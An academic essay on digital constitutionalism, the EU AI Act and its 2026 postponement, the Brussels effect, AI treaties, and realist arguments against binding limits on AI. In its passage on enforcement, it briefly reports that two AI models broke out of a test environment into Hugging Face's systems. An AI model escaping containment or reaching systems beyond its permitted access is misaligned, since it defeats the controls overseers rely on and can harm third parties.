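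Celeste (2019) defines digital constitutionalism as the ideology that adapts the values of contemporary constitutionalism to digital society. He distinguishes this ideology from the laws it inspires, which he calls the constitutionalisation of the digital environment. On his account, constitutional law maintains an equilibrium by protecting fundamental rights and balancing powers. Digital technology disturbs this equilibrium in three ways: people can exercise some rights more easily, others can violate their rights more easily, and private companies acquire power that used to belong to states. Legislators and courts have responded, for example, by creating data protection law in response to the first large computer databases of the 1960s and, in France and Costa Rica, by recognising internet access as a condition for exercising other rights.

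Celeste likens this response to Newton's third law of motion, under which every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The comparison overstates how reliably political institutions react, because a legislature can do nothing for decades, as the US Congress has done on a general privacy law.

In *The Rise of Digital Constitutionalism in the European Union* (2020), Giovanni De Gregorio, a scholar of European digital law, describes how EU policy shifted over twenty years from a liberal economic approach to one based on constitutional values. Courts made this shift first, and legislation followed. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the EU's top court held that a search engine is responsible for the personal data in its results, even though other people published that data.

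In *From Classic to Digital Constitutionalism*, a review of De Gregorio's book, Grozdanovski (2025) explains that De Gregorio distinguishes two kinds of power that platforms hold over their users. Governments delegated the first kind. When millions of people shared music illegally in the early 2000s, prosecuting them all was hopeless, so lawmakers turned to internet providers to find and block the illegal copies. Platforms hold the second kind because they write the rules of their own communities, and they can delete a post without a court order. In both cases, a private firm does a public job with little democratic control.

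Anu Bradford (2023) uses "constitution" more loosely in *Europe's Digital Constitution*. She applies the word to the EU's digital regulations as a whole, from privacy and competition law to the rules on AI, because they express the common values of fundamental rights, democracy, fairness and redistribution. The EU can create or repeal these regulations through ordinary legislation, and they have no special standing outside the EU.

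Critics of digital constitutionalism object to its vocabulary. Citizens can change a constitution, at least in principle, but a platform's users can only accept its terms or leave. The critics argue that calling those terms a social contract hides this difference and gives the company some of the legitimacy of a state. They also point out that multinational companies had great power long before the internet, whereas digital constitutionalists often write as if technology had suddenly upset a healthy balance between public and private power. In the critics' view, contract law helped create the platforms' power, so adding constitutional language may only stabilise it.

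*Reimagining Digital Constitutionalism* answers that the project began with activists who drafted bills of rights for the internet, and that its critics overstate the companies' role. It presents digital constitutionalism as an unfinished, gradual discourse meant to exhort. That is a fair defence of the activists, but it doesn't support predictions of convergence, because exhortation can be worthwhile even if nobody follows it.

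### The argument for convergence

None of these scholars sets out the thesis in quite the form Cremona rejects, but their work supplies the parts for it:

1. Digital power crosses borders.
2. National law cannot contain it alone.
3. Principles about rights are widely shared.
4. So the world's laws will converge on those principles.

Few people would deny that digital power crosses borders. The best objection is that governments can still control it, because data centres stand on some state's territory, chips come from a few factories, and companies have headquarters. But the effects still reach other countries. A decision made in California can silence a speaker in Kenya, whose government has no power over the people who made it. The premise that digital power crosses borders is therefore sound for platforms and commercial AI services. With military AI, the power that crosses the border belongs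 to another government, and states have always used weapons across borders without having to share a constitution.

The claim that national law alone cannot contain this power is weaker, and Bradford provides some of the best evidence against it. The European Commission fined Google almost $10 billion in three competition cases, and it can block a merger between two American companies even after American regulators have approved it. It needed no treaty to do this. The Union is not a nation-state, but it acted alone, and the US chip rules show that Washington can also act alone.

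Smaller countries can't do the same, because a company that dislikes their rules can leave without losing much. They therefore have good reason to want shared law. So the premise is true of most states. It is least true of the United States and China, which have less reason to bind themselves because they can act alone, and a settlement on AI would need their consent most.

When states act alone, their laws can also diverge. In *The Road Ahead of European Digital Constitutionalism*, De Gregorio understands why democracies want to extend their protection of rights beyond their borders, since private companies already apply their own standards worldwide. But authoritarian governments could cite the precedent to export censorship, and democracies might then close themselves off to protect their own values. He calls the two tendencies constitutional imperialism and constitutional protectionism,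 and hopes Europe can find a middle course.

Governments often agree on general principles, and most say they favour privacy, safety and human dignity, but they differ on how to apply them. Bradford observes that the United States and the EU both want to protect democracy online, but that the EU sometimes restricts speech to do so while American law permits the same speech. China's rules on generative AI require content to reflect socialist values and forbid it to subvert state power. A treaty could cover all three positions only if its wording were so loose that none of them had to change.

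The legal scholar Nico Krisch starts from this disagreement. In *Beyond Constitutionalism* (2010) he argues that law beyond the state consists of several legal orders, none of which has the final word over the others. He calls this pluralism and largely welcomes it, because an order that nobody can finally overrule can resist bad decisions made elsewhere. The *Kadi* case is the standard example. The UN Security Council had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's top court annulled the EU measure against him because he had received no proper hearing. The court declined to treat the UN as the higher authority on rights, although on Fassbender's reading of the Charter the Council's decision should have prevailed.

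Constitutionalists can reasonably reply that the two orders did move closer, around the idea of a fair hearing, when the Security Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to hear requests from people on its list. Peters could accept most of this account, since she too rejects a fixed ranking of norms and expects conflicts to be settled by weighing interests. She disagrees with Krisch mainly about whether a common constitutional frame holds the orders together. But *Kadi* concerned one man's bank accounts. The Council's permanent members gave up very little by letting somebody review their list, so their concession is weak evidence of what they would do with a weapon they thought they needed.

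Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A shared problem and shared principles give states a reason to cooperate, but each may prefer that others go first or that the rule bind everyone else. The argument needs a further premise, that powerful states will accept a rule even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Realists say the convergence thesis assumes this and so ignores the role of power. As Habermas describes their objection, law can restrain political power only within a state that can assert itself by force, so international law will always lack effective sanctions.

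His EU example is a serious answer, because member states do obey law that no European army enforces. But they don't prepare for war with one another. A government that loses a case at the EU court in Luxembourg may have to change its budget or its asylum rules, but complying won't expose it to invasion by a neighbour. The United States and China would have no such assurance under an agreement on military AI.

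Habermas also expects states to learn. He thinks the major powers will come to see themselves as members of a community if they take part in a common practice for long enough. Peters (2009), in *Membership in the Global Constitutional Community*, leaves open whether an international community is a precondition of constitutional law or a result of it. If it is a result, states that lack a common interest today could still develop shared law later, and Cremona's objection that there is "no shared interest" is less decisive.

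Still, something has to start the practice. Habermas acknowledges that the UN won the major powers' cooperation by giving them vetoes, which then became a major obstacle to its work. He also writes that Kant's project can continue only if the United States returns to the internationalism it embraced after the two world wars. The leading philosophical defence of a global constitution therefore makes it depend on a great power's choice, whereas Cremona describes a gradual and almost automatic process.

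The premises are also limited to companies and the rights of the people who use their products. Even if the argument succeeded completely and every country adopted the same rules on privacy, content and automated decisions, the result would be a Digital Westphalia only in the sense that states would govern firms. It would not require any army to give up any of its capabilities.

### What European governments seem to believe

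European leaders sometimes speak as Cremona says they do. In 2021 Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's digital chief, and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and said it was "our common duty" to make the digital revolution live up to its promise. Koen Lenaerts, president of the EU's top court, was asked in 2015 about the court's decision to strike down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. He asked in reply why Europe should not be proud to contribute its demanding standards to the world. Bradford, who reports both statements, shares some of this confidence and says the EU undeniably has the power of law.

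These are hopes about influence, though, not forecasts that the world will end up under one digital constitution. Official texts are usually more modest. The *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles*, which the EU's three main institutions adopted in December 2022, says that the digital transformation should benefit "all people living in the EU". The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. European governments thus kept their most sensitive uses of AI out of their own law, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that law will soon govern such uses by other states.

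The larger problem for Cremona's portrait is that European leaders have been saying much of what she says for years. She concludes that the AI Act will not protect Europeans until Europe has the industry and infrastructure to uphold its own laws. In November 2019, days before she took office as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "we must have mastery and ownership of key technologies in Europe". In a 2020 strategy, the Commission argued that European technology would strengthen "Europe's ability to define its own rules and values in the digital age". It thus treated material capacity as a condition for Europe having its own rules.

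Policy has moved the same way. Bradford lists closer screening of foreign investment in strategic technology, action against foreign subsidies, and tighter export controls that cover advanced computing and AI. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The EU's International Digital Strategy of June 2025 included competitiveness and security as aims alongside the older one of shaping global standards, which the EU planned to pursue with partner countries.

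Patroni Griffi (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, treats the AI Act as "applied constitutionalism" but also discusses the conditions for European digital sovereignty. De Gregorio and Radu list fragmentation and polarisation among the challenges to any constitutional model for protecting rights and limiting power globally. By 2025, some international lawyers had concluded that even Western policymakers no longer work within a constitutional framework they regard as global.

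The belief Cremona describes is a real tradition in European legal thought, and its language survives in speeches, but it is a caricature of what governments now expect. She makes a stronger case that Europe's means fall short of its ambitions. Bradford reports that Europe's share of world chip production fell from 44 per cent in the 1990s to about 10 per cent, and Europeans still keep much of their data on American cloud services. De Gregorio worries that strong protection of rights could slow European technology and turn the Union into a "standard-taker". Some European governments regard digital sovereignty as an overdue remedy, while others fear a "fortress Europe" that shuts out trade.

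If Europe develops powerful AI of its own, states may be no closer to agreeing on common limits. Europe could enforce its rules on foreign companies with less fear of losing their services. But it would also have capabilities that a treaty might take away, and its governments might then begin to weigh such a treaty the way Washington and Beijing do.

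## Whether national AI laws are converging

European governments could influence AI without owning much of it if other countries ended up with rules like theirs. This could happen if companies follow one country's rules everywhere because a single version of a product is cheaper, if legislatures copy one another's laws, or if governments agree on common rules by treaty or through an international body. Only treaties bind states to common rules, but they have so far achieved the least.

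### Markets and the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad without coercion or negotiation. Her *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules in other markets to avoid the cost of following several sets of rules. In the de jure form, foreign governments adopt EU-style laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) illustrates the de facto form with Apple, which put USB-C charging ports in every iPhone from the 15 onwards after the EU required them, although it could have kept its own connector elsewhere.

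No other government had to agree to this, and Bradford thinks that such convergence can happen even while great powers disagree. She holds that a jurisdiction must meet five conditions at once:

- Market size: its consumers are so numerous and wealthy that few global companies can afford to give them up.
- Regulatory capacity: its institutions have the expertise and powers to turn market size into influence.
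- Stringency: its politicians are willing to write strict rules.
- Inelastic targets: the rules apply to something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave.
- Non-divisibility: companies cannot make a separate version for each market, or do not find it worthwhile, for legal, technical, economic or reputational reasons.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to the draft AI Act and tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of it. They judged the European market large enough for multinational firms to build compliant products for it. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta later withheld their latest AI models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in 2025, so it still found the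 market worth serving, but a company that can credibly delay a product has some bargaining power.

AI is only partly an inelastic target, meaning one that cannot move to avoid regulation. Rules on selling and using AI in Europe are hard to escape, because a patient in Lyon will not move to Texas for a diagnosis from an unregulated system. But companies can train a model anywhere. Lancieri and colleagues compare this with Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where fair use protected the scanning, and showed snippets to European readers without incurring liability under European copyright law. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the Union.

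Whether an AI product can be divided by country depends on which part of it a rule affects. Training a leading model costs so much that a company is unlikely to train one for Europe and another for everyone else, so a rule that changes the model itself tends to affect users everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung call the alternative "early forking", in which developers change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two versions. But companies add filters, labels and age checks after training, and can vary them by the user's location. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025), a review of three books on digital power, Aziz Huq argues that tools for locating users have made it easier to divide products by country. Many firms already make a separate version for China.

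Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Brussels effect to be strongest for some "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, and weaker for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. All high-risk systems together made up an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market, so even a successful Brussels effect would have been narrow. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so the effect has had little chance to appear.

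### The AI Act in late 2026

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it prohibits nine practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or score exams, must meet a long list of requirements before they can be sold. Chatbots and generated images are subject to disclosure rules, and most other systems face no new rules. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

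The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026 and to those inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

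The main reasons for the delay, according to the regulation, are that technical standards were late and so were the national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, explains that the Act presumes a system complies with the law if it is built to an official standard. Without standards, a company must work out for itself what the law requires. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

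The amendments also softened some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures that help them understand it. But the EU added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system made for this purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation expressly leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to generate images, so even this strict civilian law limits sale and use but not the underlying capability.

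Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time. But the delay matters a good deal for the Brussels effect, because companies have no reason to follow a European rule elsewhere before it applies in the EU, and other governments have more time to choose differently.

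The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly linked a recall to specific incidents.

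These powers are strong in law, but few people are available to use them. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the single contact point for market surveillance (Gao Ya, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Gao Ya, 2026).

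Huq had predicted a gap of this kind. He notes that five years after the EU's data protection law took effect, national authorities had not decided about 85 per cent of the complaints filed with them. He argues that the EU writes strict digital laws because it has few large technology companies that would object and it leaves enforcement to others. The events of 2025 and 2026 partly contradict him, since European firms objected and the EU gave way.

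Some of the pressure came from Washington. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* recounts that when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that it did not go far enough. He made relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further digital reforms. If the EU loosens its rules for this reason, European and American law will become more alike because Europe has moved towards the American position. Kamath and Teevan (2025), in *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, argue that the effect is evolving, not dead, and that the EU should now seek partners abroad instead of regulatory dominance. That is reasonable advice, but it gives up the Brussels effect's original attraction, which was that the EU needed nobody else's consent.

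In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) doubts that the Brussels effect was ever likely for AI. Earlier EU digital laws dealt with familiar problems such as privacy and defamation, whereas the risks of AI are much less certain. Companies may also want regulation, because customers are more likely to trust a product that a public authority has vouched for. Crum therefore expects "experimentalist governance", in which no government sets the rules for the others. Each tries its own approach, watches the results elsewhere and borrows selectively. The EU's decision to revise the Act before most of it applied fits this description, but it could also have been a response to lobbying and tariffs that involved little learning.

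### What other countries have copied

South Korea and Japan both passed general AI laws soon after the EU did. Both are democracies with capable administrations and close trade ties to Europe, so they seem like good candidates to copy the EU's law.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 | From January 2026 | Fully from September 2025 |
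| Prohibited practices | Nine | None | None |
| Risky uses | "High-risk" systems must meet requirements before sale | "High-impact" systems need risk plans, human oversight and explanations | No such category |
| AI-generated content | Disclosure and machine-readable marks | Disclosure and labels | No specific duty |
| Very large models | Extra duties, presumed to apply above 10²⁵ training operations | Safety duties from 10²⁶ training operations, with further criteria | No specific duty |
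| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won, about $20,000 | None |

South Korea's law resembles the Act in structure and borrows much of its way of classifying AI, but its penalties are much weaker. Its list of high-impact uses includes hiring, loan decisions, medical devices and energy supply, all of which appear in some form in the European list. It covers foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users, and requires the larger ones to appoint a representative in the country. But it prohibits nothing outright, its highest fine is too small to matter to a large company, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

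Japan's AI law sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to try to cooperate with government policy. When AI violates people's rights, the government may investigate and give advice. It can put pressure on a company by publishing what it finds, but the law contains no penalties. A Japanese developer that sells in Europe must still meet European rules there, so it may also apply them at home, but Japanese law does not require this.

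Brazil came closer to copying the AI Act. In December 2024 its Senate approved a bill that prohibits some uses of AI, classes others as high-risk, and sets fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover. The bill then went to the lower house. In the United States, Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that Huq considers similar to the AI Act in regulatory style. Colorado later postponed it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

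AI laws have converged more on specific obligations than as whole statutes. Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both a label users can see and one hidden in the file's data. The EU's AI Act has similar requirements, although the EU and China disagree about nearly everything else concerning speech. A California law passed in September 2025 requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, much as the EU does. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, the same as Korea's and ten times the EU's. Because many leading developers have their headquarters in California, its law may directly affect more of them than Korea's does.

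It is hard to know how much of this is copying. Governments facing the same forged videos may independently decide to require labels. Huq makes this argument about China's privacy law, which echoes European wording but follows it only as far as the ruling party finds useful. The party has long seen the benefit of presenting itself as the protector of people's privacy against companies, and can do so without limiting its own surveillance. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the same pattern for AI, with China more likely than the United States to copy European rules but unlikely to include protections against the state. Huq adds that the EU gains nothing obvious when another country borrows one of its rules.

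### Treaties and institutions

One treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but China took no part.

The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The parties report to one another on what they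 have done, but no court hears complaints about breaches.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In its first year, states signed it but none ratified it. Signing mainly obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The American signature is especially weak evidence of consent, because the Biden administration signed the treaty and the Trump administration has taken a very different view of such agreements.

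The Trump administration has opposed international control of AI at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make rules. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. If the United States opposes a body that may only write reports, it is unlikely to accept one with powers of inspection. The panel may still be useful, since governments that disagree about the facts find it harder to agree on rules.

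China has supported the UN's role and proposed an organisation of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to share the technology with poorer countries and coordinate rules. Hosting it would give China influence over the agenda. The proposal also suggests that China, like the EU, wants to shape common rules early. Washington has little reason to join a body that its main rival designed.

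Declarations are easier to agree on, but the great powers do not sign even these together. Crum recounts that at the Paris summit of February 2025, China supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

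Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His office gives the appeal moral weight, but he cannot make governments negotiate. A year is also a short time to negotiate a treaty. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 took five years, even though the ongoing war pressed the parties to settle.

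### Why the laws might stay apart

Lancieri and colleagues explain this pattern as a game between governments and companies. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory, where its rules are easiest to enforce. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a laxer country while still selling in the first one. If they move the activity, the government can tolerate it or extend its law abroad. The United States extended its law in 2018, after a court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data when served with a warrant, wherever they store it.

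Adding other governments makes the game harder to settle. A country may offer lax rules to attract companies, as Ireland has done within the EU. Governments may also come to see a technology as a contest that one country can win only if another loses. The outcome then depends on two things: how much governments disagree about policy, and how much companies lose when they cannot sell the same product everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results:

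- Several local systems can coexist when adapting a product is cheap, as with consumer protection.
- Governments may harmonise their rules when separate ones are costly, as they partly did in competition law.
- Companies may spread one country's rules when scale matters and no other government objects strongly. This is the Brussels effect.
- The market may fragment when governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost, as with the laws on online content that led Google and Meta to leave China.

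For AI, they predict fragmentation with "occasional bursts of cooperation". They think governments value leadership in AI so highly that some may accept worse models to gain an advantage over a rival. As the cost of separate rules grows, small groups of like-minded countries may harmonise some of them. The United States and Europe might do so partly to make isolation more expensive for China.

The game helps to sort the possibilities, but it doesn't prove the forecast. It has no payoffs or equations, so it can't be used to work out how strongly governments must disagree before fragmentation results. The forecast rests on the judgement that governments see AI leadership as vital, which is close to what Cremona asserts. Later events have also weakened one supporting claim. Lancieri and colleagues expected the main bottleneck in AI to shift from chips to data, but in November 2026 the United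 States was still extending its chip controls to data centres in third countries. This gives little reason to expect harmonisation, because governments are competing over chips at least as fiercely as they were expected to compete over data.

They say their forecast would change if governments came to agree that AI threatened humanity. Broad safeguards like those for nuclear weapons might then follow. In 2025 they saw no such agreement. The idea has support, as Guterres's appeal and the Paris Call show, but not yet from the governments whose consent would matter most.

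Huq arrives at a similar forecast without a game. He expects a good deal of convergence, but only on less important questions, because the rivalry between the United States and China will keep the important ones out of reach. On ordinary digital rules, governments respond to public anxieties that are much the same everywhere, so they will often choose similar remedies. Low stakes help too. When great powers are preoccupied with energy, trade routes and armies, they leave other states some freedom to make rules about privacy or content. Huq compares Europe's digital laws to cultural exports and writes, "Like the Pope and Buckingham Palace, the GDPR has no regiments." (The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.)

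The record on labelling fits Huq's argument well. China, Korea and the EU all require labels because labels are cheap and popular, and no government gives up any power by requiring them. His premise that digital regulation has low stakes is now weaker. In 2025 he wrote that a great power might be able to do without generative AI, unlike oil or guns. Since then the United States has tightened its controls on the chips that run such models, and China has drafted controls on exporting the models themselves. If AI is now as essential to great powers as oil and guns, there is less room for easy agreement than he thought.

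Bakos, Zaman and Dimitropoulos give a more hopeful account in *From the Ashes of the “Empires”*, an essay on the rules for moving data between countries. They argue that the three models of digital regulation Bradford described are becoming more alike. In her account, the United States relied on markets, China on the state and the EU on rights. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for global trade rules that would have stopped governments from requiring companies to keep data at home. China, which had the strictest controls, relaxed them for some companies with business abroad. The EU still allows personal data to leave only for countries that protect it adequately, but it now also treats control over data as a matter of industrial strategy.

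This convergence is real, and Bakos and colleagues think it may reduce friction. But the three powers increasingly share a wish to decide for themselves. In 2023, the US moved closer to China's policy by rejecting a common rule. Bakos and colleagues recognise these limits, describing a convergence of methods but not of goals. They expect flexible arrangements on particular subjects and fewer comprehensive, binding treaties. They study data flows, where all three powers lose money if trade stops. A rule on AI capabilities would lack that incentive, so even this hopeful case gives little support to a Digital Westphalia in the sense of mutual restraint.

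### What the laws leave out

All of this evidence concerns civilian AI. The AI Act's exemption for military, defence and national security systems depends on a system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. If an army's system is later used for civilian purposes, the Act applies to that use.

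The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. South Korea's AI law also has an exclusion for defence and security, and the UN General Assembly limited its scientific panel and Global Dialogue to non-military matters.

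These exclusions help to explain why governments accepted the civilian rules. France could support strict rules on hiring software without considering their effect on its air force. If the drafters had included weapons, several governments might have refused to sign or demanded much weaker duties. Civilian agreement therefore does not mean that military agreement will follow. Market pressure will not produce military agreement either, because it works on companies that want European customers, and the Chinese army does not need access to the European market for its targeting software.

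Differences between national AI laws are equally weak evidence that states cannot agree on shared rules. The United States and the Soviet Union had almost no economic law in common when they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972.

Civilian and military rules overlap on general-purpose models, because companies can supply the same models to businesses and armed forces. When the European Commission tests one of these models, it may learn something about what a military version could do. But the EU AI Act doesn't cover versions built only for armed forces, so it gives the Commission no right to inspect them.

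## The realist argument, step by step

With its missing steps filled in, the realist case against a Digital Westphalia runs as follows:

1. States have no common authority above them, so they put survival first.
2. AI for prediction and war bears on survival.
3. Rivals therefore share no interest in limiting it.
4. Rules without force behind them do not bind.
5. So no great power will accept binding limits on its own AI.
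6. So there will be no Digital Westphalia.

Whether AI affects states' survival is a factual question about weapons and intelligence work. Even if it does, a realist must still show that states would therefore refuse limits, and realists disagree about that.

### Survival without a common authority

The classic source for the opening premise is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz starts from anarchy, which for realists means only that no government stands above states. A state under attack has no police to call, so it must be ready to defend itself. Waltz calls this a self-help system, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote his conclusion that "security is the highest end". Unlike Hans Morgenthau, who traced conflict to a will to power, Waltz assumes only that states want to survive, so his argument applies even if every leader is peaceful.

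John Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions. States live in anarchy, they all have some ability to hurt one another, they can never be certain of one another's intentions, they want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. No single assumption makes states aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they give every state reason to fear the others and to want as much power over them as it can get. A rival that is friendly today can quickly turn hostile, and nobody will come to the rescue if it does.

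Other realists think states mostly want to preserve the existing balance of power, not to dominate it. A government that wants only to be safe might settle for parity with its rival in AI, whereas one that wants dominance would not. The premise that states put survival first also leaves open which policies serve survival, and such states would want a limit if it made both sides safer.

### Relative gains and cheating

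Realists get from survival to "no shared interest" through relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with a rival. Joseph Grieco developed this idea in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a reply to scholars who thought states could cooperate despite anarchy. Open University course material quotes Grieco's view that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", since their security ultimately rests on those capabilities. A state may therefore turn down a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more.

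A cap on AI would raise this problem even if it set the same limit for both sides. Suppose the United States and China each agreed not to train any model using more than a certain amount of computation. The side with better algorithms would get more out of the same computation, and the side with more chips would give up more. Each government would have to work out which effect was larger, and it might not know.

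Duncan Snidal accepts that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two rivals, but finds that it matters much less when more than two compete. It also matters less if the rivals were not already in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the other does. This is a serious objection to Grieco's general claim, but a weak one for AI, where two states are far ahead of the rest. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, where Grieco, Powell and Snidal continue the dispute, Grieco complains that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it.

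States also fear that the other side will cheat. Mearsheimer thinks this fear is worst in military affairs, because weapons can shift the balance of power quickly and a state that cheats successfully might win a war before its victim recovers.

Yet Mearsheimer writes that rivals can strike arms control deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy worries about cheating, and he gives the Cold War agreements as his example. So even one of the most pessimistic realists rejects the general claim that rivals share no interest in limits. The argument depends on a narrower claim, that limits on AI would upset the balance of power or that neither side could detect cheating in time. No theory of international politics can establish this alone, because it is a claim about AI.

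### Why promises fail

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) provides the best theoretical support for the narrower claim. War is costly, so there should always be some peaceful bargain that both sides prefer to fighting, and Fearon asks why they fail to reach it. One reason may be that each side has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good bargain but cannot trust each other to keep it, even if they understand each other's motives perfectly.

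Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by punishing betrayal the next time they meet, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't punish the one who betrayed him.

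States face this problem when striking first brings a large enough advantage. Let A's chance of winning be p₁ if it attacks and p₂ if it waits for B to attack, and let a and b be the shares of the disputed prize that the two sides would lose by fighting. A peaceful division can hold without an enforcer only if p₁ − p₂ is less than a + b. If each side would lose a tenth of the prize, peace can hold when attacking first raises A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but not when it raises it by 30. Fearon doubts that this has ever caused a war by itself. He finds that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first did not reason this way. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

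He considers shifts in power more important. Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 unit a year, and each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. B would lose 1 unit by fighting, and the winner would take everything from then on. B has a 50 per cent chance of winning this year but only 20 per cent from next year. If B fights now, it can expect 5 − 1 = 4. If it waits, A can hold it from next year to shares worth a total of only 0.9 today. Even if A gave B everything this year, B would get only 1.9, so it attacks. An equal split for ever would be worth 5 to each side and spare both the losses of war. But B knows that A could break a promise to split equally next year, when B would be too weak to resist.

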